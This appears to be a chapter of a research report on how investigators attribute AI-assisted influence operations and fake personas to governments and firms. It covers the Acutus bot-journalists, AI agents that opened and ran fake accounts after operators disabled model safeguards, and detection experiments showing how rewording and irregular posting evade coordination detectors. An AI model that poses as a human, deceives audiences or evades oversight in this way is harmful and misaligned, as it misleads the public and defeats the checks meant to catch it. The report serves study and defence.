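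This is one of the most complete public chains of evidence linking a fake persona to a government. It runs from the accounts to the mail domains, then to the software, and then to an employee, an employer and a security service. Outsiders can assess the first links more easily than the last ones, which probably depend on intelligence that the department did not publish. The government also only had to show a judge probable cause for a search or seizure, a much lower standard than proof at a trial. It announced no criminal charges with the seizure, so no defendant tested the evidence in court.

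Because the operators used an American domain provider, the investigators had legal power over part of the operation. The department argued that using US domains for the FSB's benefit violated sanctions law, and that paying for them violated money-laundering law. If the operators had rented everything in Russia, the same personas could have posted the same videos, but a US court could not have ordered the domains seized.

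### The web designer behind Endless Mayfly

Meta named an organization without a court case by comparing evidence from many years. Endless Mayfly is Citizen Lab's name for a long-running Iranian operation that imitated news sites. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the operation to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), a propaganda group that the United States has sanctioned for being owned or controlled by Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

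The operation dates back to 2013, and Meta first removed part of it in 2018. Its early sites had addresses almost identical to those of real newspapers, such as alettehad.net for the Emirati newspaper at alittihad.ae. Later sites had their own brands and were aimed at particular audiences. The operators also invented journalists and students, and sometimes reused a persona in another campaign years later.

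The operators changed their infrastructure less than their brands. According to Meta, they relied for years on a small Iranian hosting company and a limited range of IP addresses. In early 2024 they moved many of the sites to new addresses at the same time, apparently to hide them. Anyone watching the old addresses could see which sites moved together, and so which were connected.

Newer sites also shared analytics tags (codes that report a site's visitors to its owner), plugins, and a page footer format. Each of these might be common by itself, but when Meta's investigators searched for the combination, they found that it was extremely rare. It led them to an Iranian web designer who had operated a core cluster of the network that Meta removed in 2018. Meta connected him to sites aimed at the 2024 US election.

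The designer is good evidence that the campaigns are connected, because a competitor would have little reason to copy an obscure footer and a decade of hosting records would be hard to fake. He is weaker evidence of who sponsored them, since web designers have many clients. Meta says it had several corroborating lines of evidence from internal and public sources, but its summary does not show which of them connects the designer to IUVM. Readers can therefore check more of the evidence for a single Iranian operation than of the evidence that IUVM was behind it. Pamment and Smith mention earlier public evidence from the security company FireEye, which linked IUVM to the Iranian government in 2018.

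### GoLaxy's plans

Outsiders had the reverse problem with GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that grew out of research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They knew the organization but could not identify its personas. In August 2025, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University wrote in *The New York Times* about a leak of about 400 pages of company documents. The documents describe a system called GoPro that would collect social media posts, build profiles of people and generate tailored content through realistic personas. The profiles covered at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

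Benson and Goldstein concluded that GoLaxy had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan and might be preparing to do so in the United States. The documents are good evidence of what the company had built or wanted to sell, but weaker evidence of what it had deployed, because technology companies often describe a planned feature as if it already worked. They also do not show that GoLaxy ran a campaign against Americans. A file on a senator could support a persona operation, but it could also be part of an ordinary monitoring service for a government client.

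GoLaxy denied creating a bot network or doing psychological profiling, and said its products mainly used open-source data. It also removed references to its government work from its website after reporters contacted it. The removal suggests that the company found those references embarrassing, but it does not show that any particular account was fake. Investigators would need to match the documents to live accounts, for example by finding a persona's unpublished biography in a company file and the same biography on X. One such match would be stronger evidence of deployment than many more planning documents.

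### The network that favored the United States

Most cases that Western companies publish concern their governments' rivals, but in July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed accounts that promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East and criticized Russia, China and Iran. These were the personas with collaged portraits that Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described in *Unheard Voice*.

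Twitter listed the "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Great Britain, while Meta listed only the United States. Twitter's data also contained accounts from the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, an overt US military program that ran news sites for foreign audiences. Those accounts suggested a military connection, but Graphika and Stanford did not name an organization. An overt account in the same dataset does not prove that the same people ran the covert ones, and an American contractor or a private group could have copied material from the military's sites.

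The next month, *The Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its clandestine online influence operations after the takedowns. US Central Command, which oversees military operations in the Middle East, declined to say whether its personnel or contractors had created the accounts. In November 2022, Meta said it had found links to "individuals associated with the US military". This considerably narrowed the range of possible operators, but the phrase could describe soldiers, civilian employees or contractors, and it does not identify who approved the campaign.

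In June 2024, Reuters reported that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines and elsewhere. A senior Defense Department official acknowledged the campaign but declined to give details. Reuters also reported that a military review found the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, did too little to hide where the accounts came from. The company declined to comment. The official's acknowledgment makes military involvement in the 2022 network more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it concerns a different campaign.

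### Reporters who were not people

The evidence was similarly lopsided for The Wire by Acutus, a news website that appeared in December 2025. Someone using the name "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, with questions about a Tennessee bill. Calvin could not find a reporter by that name at the site. He forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, director of the AI safety nonprofit The Midas Project, who published an investigation in *Model Republic*.

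Johnston could show that AI was involved from the site's publicly accessible code, without relying on the style of the email. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that the code included a button to generate a story draft and fields for material that the AI would use when writing questions. Anyone with a browser could also read records of the editorial process. The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 of its 94 stories as needing revision, but the site published them anyway. A detection tool classified 69 percent of the articles as fully machine-written and another 28 percent as partly so, which is consistent with the code but adds little to that evidence.

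The suspected sponsor is much harder to establish. People had shared the site's articles on X only four times, and two of those posts came from Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading The Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates). The super PAC's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

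All of these relationships could be real even if the super PAC never paid for an article. Hynes might have shared the stories because they helped his clients, and Novus might do unrelated work for Targeted Victory. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Novus ran the site, a 70 percent chance that, if so, it ran the site for Targeted Victory, and a 70 percent chance that, if both are true, Targeted Victory was acting for the super PAC. The chance that all three are true is only about 34 percent.

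Acutus also quoted Hynes praising a governor's housing policy that matched the position of another Novus client. The site published favorable articles about the pharmaceutical and cryptocurrency industries and several Republican Senate campaigns. Johnston noted that this mixture resembled a public relations firm's client list. If the articles do reflect a client list, Novus is a more likely operator, but AI companies are only one of several possible customers.

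Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* calls the links to OpenAI "circumstantial" and "not a smoking gun". He asked the company about them and had no reply by publication. Even if the super PAC paid for the site, the fact that OpenAI's president backs the super PAC would not show that the company ordered the articles. An invoice or a message assigning a story would be much better evidence.

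### False flags, contractors and unwitting staff

A false flag is an operation designed to look like someone else's. During Alabama's 2017 Senate election, the Republican candidate Roy Moore suddenly gained many Twitter followers with Russian-language profiles, and news outlets reported on them. *The New York Times* later obtained an internal project report in which Democratic operatives described an "elaborate 'false flag' operation" to suggest that a Russian botnet was supporting Moore. Jonathon Morgan, whose cybersecurity firm was involved, called the work a small experiment and said he did not recognize the claim about the botnet.

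The operatives only had to supply the kind of evidence that people were already looking for. Cyrillic names on an account or Hebrew characters in a website's metadata take almost no effort to add. Investigators can reduce the risk of being misled by giving more weight to evidence that would have been hard to fake, such as a ten-year history with one Iranian hosting company, or that the operator apparently tried to hide. Meliorator's mail domains seem to have been hidden, since they were visible mainly to X and to the people who ran the accounts.

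A client can also hide behind a contractor, a possibility that Citizen Lab left open for PRISONBREAK. Some contractors do not know who the client is.

In December 2025, Meta reported that freelancers in Mali, Burkina Faso, Nigeria and several other African countries had run Pages that looked like local news outlets and criticized partnerships with France and the United States. Meta removed 67 Facebook accounts and 70 Pages, which had spent about $107,300 on advertisements. Some of the freelancers offered their services on sites such as Upwork. Meta concluded that they were likely working for people in Russia, apparently without knowing it.

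The freelancers seemed to work independently, but they ran the same or slightly altered advertisements, often within two days of each other. They also disguised sensitive words in the same way, such as "4ng0la" and "fr@nce". These similarities suggest that the freelancers received instructions from one place outside Meta's services, but don't identify who sent them. Meta did not publish the evidence it used to link the operation to Russia.

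A second case had more direct evidence of the client. A freelancer in Cameroon ran two supposedly independent outlets, Allô Afrique and Derniere Minute, whose videos sometimes featured RT employees without saying where they worked. Meta thought he was likely working for RT staff and may have known who the sponsor was. Investigators need to find out what a contractor knew before they rely on a denial, because a willing participant has a reason to protect the client. An unwitting one might tell reporters everything he knows once he learns of the deception.

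### What X's location labels show

In November 2025, X began to publish some of the location evidence that platforms usually keep private. A page called "About this account" showed the country or region where an account was based, when it had joined and how often it had changed its username. Users quickly found popular accounts that claimed to be American but were labeled as based abroad. One of them, MAGA Nation, had nearly 400,000 followers and was labeled as based in Eastern Europe.

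A location label is useful when it contradicts a persona's claimed home, but it can be wrong. X warned that travel could affect the location, and soon after launch it withdrew a field showing where an account was created because the information was unreliable for older accounts. The label for Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, placed him in Poland. Critics treated this as proof that he was an impostor, and he responded with a video of himself in Gaza. People also circulated screenshots that appeared to place the US Department of Homeland Security's account in Israel, but Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said they were fake.

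A VPN or proxy can also give an account the wrong location. X displays a warning when it suspects that someone is using one, but it may not detect every service. Pamment and Smith warned in 2022 that VPNs and proxies can lead researchers who rely on IP addresses to blame the wrong country. Meliorator's proxies were meant to exploit this reliance on IP addresses.

Even an accurate foreign label does not show that an account is politically sponsored. X pays some users according to the engagement they attract, so a person in Lagos or Dhaka can earn money by pretending to be an American Trump supporter. Investigators can use the labels to choose accounts for closer examination, then look for shared domains, payments or instructions. But the labels would not have helped with the African freelancers, because a correct label would have placed them in Mali or Burkina Faso, where they lived, and made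 their supposed local news outlets look more authentic.

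## What changes when AI agents run the personas?

An AI agent is a model connected to software such as a web browser, so it can carry out tasks with many steps instead of only producing text. It can do much of the same work as a freelancer who runs fake news Pages, without pay or sleep, and without the risk that the freelancer might talk to a reporter.

### From scripts to agents

A scripted bot follows rules a programmer wrote in advance, such as posting a link at nine each morning or liking everything a certain account publishes. If the programmer adds a language model, the bot can write a new comment each time, but the rules still determine when and where it comments. The Israeli "Mother-Child" network seems to have worked this way. Its operators connected automated accounts to an AI platform's API, which lets programs send requests to a model.

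With an agent, the model also chooses the action. Suppose an operator gives an agent a description of Lena Hofbauer, the invented nurse from Graz, and the goal of turning Austrians against aid to Ukraine. The software around the model sends it a page from her feed and notes on her earlier posts. The model replies with an action, such as answering a neighbor's complaint about hospital waiting times. The software posts the answer, adds it to the notes and sends the next page. Nobody had to foresee the complaint or write a rule for it, and the notes make Hofbauer less likely to contradict herself, for example by saying she works in pediatrics one month and surgery the next.

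Readers may not be able to tell a comment posted by an AI agent from one posted by a script that uses a language model. Claims that agents ran a campaign therefore usually depend on evidence from the operators, their machines or the platforms.

### The campaigns reported in September 2026

On September 18, 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in The New York Times that agents had handled every stage of several campaigns, from opening accounts to coordinating messages (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). Iran, China and groups in Israel had reportedly built the agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false posts about politics and current events.

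These claims come from unnamed security researchers and US officials who were not authorized to speak publicly. The officials said that in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating a fake account. A republished version of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that investigators found the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to be state-backed and traced two Israeli ones to private companies. The sources for that finding are also unnamed, and they called the campaigns crude.

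The experts named in the article spoke about the technology in general. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that people can run open models on their own hardware, where no company can shut the models down.

### IntelEye's explanation

IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, was founded in Tel Aviv in 2023 by former employees of NSO Group, a spyware firm that the United States has blacklisted. An unnamed US security official said that the company's agents had created thousands of accounts on four platforms. The accounts replied to posts about Israel's upcoming election and published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

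IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the Times that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). He described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, in this case DeepSeek. He said IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 were operational. The agents left comments to boost engagement and were not very successful.

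Sellek's statement is the best public evidence that agents have run a large set of fake accounts, because it comes from the operator and is on the record. He and the official disagree about the purpose, and about whether the agents opened the accounts or the company bought them. Posting on both sides of an election is consistent with a test, but also with a demonstration for future clients. In either case, people who read the comments could not have known they were part of an experiment.

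### How automated was the Iranian network?

The Iranian campaign closely resembles a network described in Meta's August 2026 report. Meta removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The personas were activists, students and graphic designers who claimed to live in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts and tagged real journalists and politicians in the hope of collaborating with them.

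The operators also sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets, without success, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. A Meta spokesperson called the engagement "meaningful but limited".

The Times describes accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, shared memes and anti-Republican views, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Both sources very likely describe the same network, but they differ on how much of it was automated.

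| Question | The New York Times | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who opened the accounts? | AI agents | Does not say |
| Who made the posts? | AI agents | The operators, with AI generating "some" of the content |
| Which model? | A Chinese open-weight model | Does not say |
| Who was behind it? | The Iranian state | "Actors in Iran" |
| What is the basis? | Unnamed officials and researchers | Meta's own investigation |

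Meta found that people in Iran ran 35 fake accounts and used AI for part of the content. Its findings don't establish that agents opened the accounts or chose what to post. The officials may have had evidence from the operators' machines that Meta lacked or did not publish. But a small team could run 35 accounts by hand, so the network's size is no reason to assume that agents were involved.

The Times supported its story with Meta's remark that AI is now part of automated systems that work "with minimal human intervention". In Meta's report, this remark follows the example of the Israeli "Mother-Child" network, not the Iranian one, and the sentence continues "per unit of output". The missing words narrow the claim, because a system may need almost no human work for each comment while people still choose the targets, write the instructions and replace blocked accounts. In the same publication,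 Meta wrote that it had not yet seen agents "deployed extensively at scale by threat actors", and that human, technical and organizational bottlenecks still prevented full automation.

### The argument about swarms

The most prominent warning about agents, which came before these cases, is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy article in *Science*. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

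Schroeder and colleagues start from the limits of human labor. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A human team is expensive and can test only a few messages at a time. A swarm of AI agents could try many versions, keep those that work and stay active in a community for months. Its members would look like independent people who happen to agree, and people often adjust their views to match what their peers seem to believe. Schroeder and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus".

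A crucial assumption is that the need for human labor limited the older campaigns. If the Internet Research Agency failed because strangers on the internet rarely change anyone's political opinions, a thousand AI agents might fail for the same reason. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues themselves present the harms as conditional, and say that platform design and public skepticism could reduce them.

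The 2026 campaigns match only part of the definition. If the officials are right, the agents shared goals, needed little human input and worked on several platforms. But campaigns described as "crude" probably don't meet the rest of the definition, which requires agents to keep up a convincing identity for months and learn from their audience.

Some evidence suggests established operators are moving in another direction. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* used machine learning to identify undisclosed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. According to Cyber Security News, both groups halved their posting while improving the content, and they repurposed old accounts instead of having agents create new ones. The number of active accounts in each group stayed between 5,000 and 11,000. These figures come from the company's own classifier, which would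 be most likely to miss accounts that behave like ordinary users, so they might not include a successful swarm.

### Agents that coordinate without orders

Researchers can study agents in simulations, where they know which accounts belong to a campaign. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a social network of 50 agents. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 leaned toward the campaign's views and half against them.

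The researchers ran three versions, three times each, for 50 rounds. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met in a private channel every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, which another agent combined into a shared plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Shared plan | Ordinary agents |
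|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to other campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of their posts (maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity in what they reposted (maximum 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Agents that knew who their teammates were supported one another about as much as agents that planned together. Even agents that knew only the goal behaved in ways a coordination detector could pick up. The ordinary users were also language-model agents, so the shared model alone cannot explain why their behavior differed. The difference probably comes from the common goal and hashtag.

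The setup made coordination easy to find. All ten agents pushed one new hashtag in a network of 50, so they would come across one another's posts. Orlando and colleagues did not ask the agents to avoid detection. A real campaign might spread its accounts among millions of users and give them different topics.

### How well detectors find reworded campaigns

Antonakaki and Ioannidis made detection harder in their Telegram experiment with invented campaigns. The table shows the percentage of times each detector ranked a random campaign channel above a random real one, where guessing would give 50%.

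| What the detector compares | An easy campaign | Score | A harder campaign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels copy one text | 100 | Each channel rewords it | 36–53 |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 95–97 | They post over six hours | 42–54 |
| Similar words | Reworded posts with distinctive names | 86–93 | Vague claims without such names | 74–80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day per channel | 100 | One vague post a day per channel | 87–94 |

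Even a score of 87 is less useful than it looks, because real channels greatly outnumbered the ten in the campaign. In the hardest case, each campaign channel made one claim a day in its own borrowed voice, among ten ordinary posts. The detector could catch eight of the ten only by also flagging 16.6 percent of the real channels, or roughly 30. It wrongly flagged 29 percent of the channels that collect open-source reports on the war, but only 2 percent of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Such a detector can mistake channels that relay the same news agencies for coordinated ones.

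These campaigns followed a fixed plan, so they tested model-written text, not agents that choose their own actions. Antonakaki and Ioannidis came closer to that in a second experiment, which simulated Telegram. One language model, Qwen2.5-72B, played 100 channels based on real ones and decided what to post and forward. When the researchers added a campaign, the detector that compares meaning scored only about 60. To catch 80 percent of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the innocent ones.

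The detector failed because the simulated channels were so alike that a campaign could not stand out. By the detector's measure, a typical simulated channel was about 40 times as similar to the others as a typical real channel was. On a platform where people write most of the posts, this similarity might help investigators find agents. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that this advantage could shrink as more ordinary users let AI write or rewrite their posts.

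The simulation also showed that when a campaign succeeds, investigators who rely on the detector can mistake some of the campaign's audience for part of the operation. Some ordinary channels saw the campaign's posts and began to repeat its claims in their own words. In two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 ordinary channels did this, and the detector flagged 11 of them each time.

Detectors do much better on botnets that researchers already know. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) classified 98.5 percent of accounts correctly in a collection built around the fox8 network, and 97.5 percent in a simulated one. But researchers found fox8 because some of its accounts posted a chatbot's refusals, so the fox8 score is weaker evidence that software can recognize a new botnet whose operators are more careful.

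Other simulations measure influence instead of detection. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with up to 100,000 agents and measured how far a campaign moved the beliefs of simulated civilians, compared with a matched run without the campaign. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) found that coordinated agents could push simulated opinion in a chosen direction. Neither result shows that real people would respond the same way, and Olejnik and colleagues state that theirs is not an estimate of real-world persuasion.

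### Signals that agents weaken

Investigators have already observed personas that don't repeat the same text, for example in the varied pro-Trump replies that Clemson University researchers found on X in 2024. A language model is enough to vary the text. Agents could also vary the personas' behavior, so that one argues, another asks questions and a third mostly posts about football, but this is still largely a prediction.

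Fixed posting schedules are also likely to become less useful for detection. Schroeder and colleagues expect irregular posting to defeat detectors that look for accounts acting in unison, and the Telegram experiment supports this, although an ordinary script can also spread out its posts. The Chinese accounts that Twitter exposed in 2019 posted during Beijing office hours, presumably because people ran them. Agents could hide those hours by posting at any time. But the people supervising the agents still have working days, so changes of topic or target might continue to follow office hours.

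Chatbots had already made language errors less common, and agents could extend this fluency to conversation. A human operator with a translated script may be unable to answer a stranger who replies in dialect, but an agent can do so within seconds. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user".

### Signals that agents may add

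Agents built on the same model may write and behave alike, though the evidence so far comes from simulations. In the simulated Telegram, both the agents' wording and their behavior set them apart from the real channels they imitated. On the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the agents roughly doubled their posts about the region's conflicts, while the real channels increased theirs more than tenfold. The agents also tended to forward the same posts, and the most widely forwarded one reached 12 channels, compared with six in the real data.

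Such habits would identify a model, not an operator, since unrelated customers can download the same one.

The software around the model, often called a harness, may leave traces too. It determines how an agent reads a page, which tools it can use and what it does after an error. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) is about recognizing the models and harnesses behind automated cyberattacks, and cites related work on identifying browser agents by how they use a page's interface. A social media platform could look for similar traces, but nobody quoted in the reports on the 2026 campaigns described catching them this way. Finding the same rare, custom-built harness behind two networks would be better evidence that they have the same operator than finding a widely used one, which would again identify only the tool.

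Platforms would also have to allow for honest automation. Schroeder and colleagues mention people who openly use an AI assistant to take part in public debate because they lack the time or the language skills. As this becomes more common, proof that software runs an account will be weaker evidence that the account is deceptive.

If agents really do open hundreds of accounts by themselves, the most concrete new signal is a burst of registrations, which a platform could see, perhaps with the same sequence of steps. But IntelEye says it bought its accounts, and Two Six found operators reusing old ones. Buying accounts avoids the burst, although a sudden change of subject may still reveal the sale. Only about a tenth of IntelEye's accounts were operational. Whether platforms had blocked the rest or the seller had supplied unusable accounts, getting working accounts was harder than getting a model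 to run them.

AI agents still need an internet connection, and a suspicious pattern of IP addresses would be the same clue whether a person or an agent ran the persona. The Iranian personas used only proxy and hosting addresses in the United States and Canada. This hid their country, but a real student in San Diego would normally connect from a home or mobile network at least some of the time. Meta does not say whether this pattern exposed the network.

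For attribution, the biggest change may be in how operators give orders. Human teams need instructions, and those messages can leak. Orlando's agents coordinated with only a common goal, and Schroeder and colleagues predict that investigators will have to shift effort from tracing commands to understanding how groups of agents behave. Still, someone has to set the goal, provide the computers and obtain the accounts. An agent also needs its goal in words, so the operator may state plainly in its instruction file what a human team would have left unsaid. If the operator keeps that file on a private machine, investigators will probably need a search warrant, an informant or a leak to read it.

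## How far can the published cases be trusted as a sample?

Nearly everything the public knows about AI-generated personas comes from operations that someone caught and chose to describe. Most of these operations were clumsy, which could mean that AI-enabled campaigns usually are, or that investigators mainly find the clumsy ones.

### Graphika's case that the fears were overstated

In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would bring in more operators and make campaigns larger, more persuasive and harder to discover. Almost three years later, in *Cheap Tricks*, Graphika compared such expectations with nine operations that had used AI.

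| Operation | What the operators used AI for | What Graphika noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | Content for sites imitating real news outlets | Little engagement outside pro-Kremlin communities |
| CopyCop | Rewriting and translating news for invented local outlets | Near-identical headlines; prompts left in articles |
| Spamouflage | Presenters, profile pictures and American personas | Lips out of step with speech; faulty grammar |
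| Falsos Amigos | Summaries and translations of articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | CGTN's logo still visible in some pictures |
| Shadow Play | Voiceovers and thumbnails for more than 4,500 pro-China YouTube videos | 120 million views, but few genuine-looking comments |
| Sneer Review | Short posts and replies to them | Campaigns repeated weekly, with only artificial amplification |
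| Operation Overload | Fake voices, including Tom Cruise's in a film about the Olympics | Little reach beyond its own network |
| Operation Undercut | Cartoons and videos attacking Moldova's president | Engagement mostly from its own accounts |
| Pro-India YouTube channels | Voices of celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey | Voices easy to recognize as fake; views without likes |

The analysts concluded that AI had lowered the standard of these campaigns by making production cheap and fast. They called the expectation of more sophisticated and convincing operations "largely overstated". They also cited the companies' own assessments of the 2024 elections, in which Meta judged the impact of AI on its platforms "modest and limited in scope" and Anthropic put election-related activity at less than 0.5 percent of its models' use, rising to just over 1 percent before the American vote. Anthropic's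 figure is weak support, because it presumably includes ordinary questions about voting, and a few hundred busy propaganda accounts would barely change it.

Dina Sadek, one of the two Graphika analysts, told NBC News that the danger was still real, in an interview that Graphika later quoted.

The evidence of low reach is less clear than the evidence of low quality. Shadow Play's videos averaged roughly 27,000 views each. Graphika discounts these views because few real people seemed to comment. The views could still be real, since people often watch without commenting, or operators could have bought them. Graphika also found minimal engagement with CopyCop's posts, but it notes that VIGINUM reported very high visibility for the same operation. Both findings could be right if a story gets few likes where it first appears and many views after a popular account repeats it.

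### Careless operations are easier to catch

Graphika points out that these campaigns rely on infrastructure that lets researchers "easily identify signs of inauthenticity". The main objection to treating the published cases as a representative sample is that operators who avoid leaving such signs are less likely to end up in a case study.

Nine careless cases are poor evidence that careful operations are rare, because careful ones may be much harder to find. Suppose 100 operations are running, 80 careless and 20 careful, and investigators find 60 percent of the careless ones but only 5 percent of the careful ones. They would know of 48 careless operations and one careful one. If an analyst picked nine of these 49 at random, there would be an 82 percent chance that all nine were careless, even though a fifth of all operations were careful.

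But some operations came to light through something other than flaws in their posts. The FBI told Facebook about Peace Data, Dark Clark's operators described their work in reports they wrote with ChatGPT, and someone leaked GoLaxy's documents. Peace Data reached few people even though it hired real writers. The GoLaxy documents described a much more capable system, but Graphika had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign with those capabilities. These cases are some evidence against a large hidden population of successful campaigns, but they don't rule one out, because operators who use open-weight models and keep their work secret could escape discovery by all three routes.

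Since *Cheap Tricks* appeared in November 2025, OpenAI has placed the "Bogus Bylines" articles, which real outlets published, in Category Four of the Breakout Scale. It has also placed Dark Clark in Category Five, though on weaker evidence. "Largely overstated" fairly described the cases known in 2025, but it would be harder to defend now.

Some AI personas do attract an audience, and investigators still can't tell who runs them. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) described more than 300 accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites. Over 150 used a recurring cast of invented commentators, while more than 140 YouTube channels used deepfakes of real people such as the television host Rachel Maddow. One invented commentator appeared on 154 channels and became a meme. Viewers subscribed and sometimes asked questions in the comments.

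Anti-Western and pro-China commentary recurred, but much of the material was factual, and most of the YouTube videos had a label disclosing the use of AI. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that the accounts were linked, and they thought some might exist to earn money from views. These personas may be unrelated to any influence operation, or they may belong to one that nobody has recognized.

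### Whom investigators look for

Of the nine operations Graphika covered, four were Russian or aligned with Russia, and four were Chinese or promoted China. This partly reflects how active those two countries are. But investigators also find new activity by watching accounts they already know, as Graphika did when Spamouflage accounts posted the Wolf News bulletins. A political party or marketing firm running its first covert campaign has no known accounts to watch.

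Campaigns that favor Western governments rarely appear in the published cases. OODA Loop's *The Stanford Internet Observatory and Covert Influence Operations* quotes Stanford's researchers as calling the network that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022 the most extensive covert pro-Western case that open-source researchers had analyzed. Western governments may run fewer such campaigns, or Western companies may receive fewer tips about them. The published cases fit both explanations.

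Domestic campaigns in poorer countries are easy to miss for a different reason. Goodwin and Jackson (2022), in *Global Perspectives on Influence Operations Investigations*, found that investigators in the Global South lack capacity, funding and attention the most, and that those in unstable or authoritarian countries risk their safety and freedom. Anthropic's Kenyan case, for example, began with a tip from another American company.

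Companies then decide which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot inspect AI companies' logs to see which ones they left out. Yearly counts of published cases also partly reflect Meta's publishing schedule, which has changed several times. Meta lists separate takedown announcements in 2019, monthly reports from early 2020 to early 2022, and quarterly reports from then until May 2025. In August 2025 it said it was changing the format, and further reports followed in December 2025 and in March and August 2026.

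Academic studies have the same problem, because most use accounts that a platform has already removed. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) analyzes 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021, and notes that Twitter no longer provides the data. The sample can shrink further after a takedown. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) compares the Internet Research Agency's accounts on Twitter and Reddit. Of 944 named Reddit accounts, the researchers recovered posts from 146, which tended to be the more active ones, and could use 96.

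Findings about one caught campaign may not even apply to other caught campaigns. In *Five Myths About Influence Operations*, Ferrara (2026) retested five common claims on 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns, and all five weakened or reversed. For example, the campaigns' own accounts supplied at most 5.3 percent of the reach of the top posts, and outside audiences supplied the rest, contrary to the claim that operations make their own posts go viral. Ferrara also found that the accounts coordinated 7 to 70 times more tightly than comparable real users. That result may be partly circular, since Twitter could have caught some of these accounts because they coordinated so tightly.

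### What researchers lost after 2023

A random sample avoids much of this bias because it includes accounts that nobody suspects. Yang's and Ricker's teams could count generated faces this way because they collected their Twitter data in the first half of 2023. Twitter (now X) withdrew its free research access that year, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X still sold data, with one tier priced at $5,000 a month.

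American teams that had helped find operations also shrank or closed. In 2024 Stanford cut back its Internet Observatory, which had worked on the LinkedIn faces and the pro-Western network, though the university denied that it was dismantling the program. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared information with social media companies. Two months later Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, which he accused of censoring Americans. As a result, companies may get fewer tips.

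The European Union has tried to restore access by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles eligible researchers to public data from very large platforms. A separate procedure lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced the rules for these requests in July 2025.

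The second route has been slow. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and were rejected almost four months later. The application failed five of seven requirements. It didn't prove that the team's members qualified as researchers, because the team sent documents in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data, but four months is too long for an investigator following a live campaign to wait.

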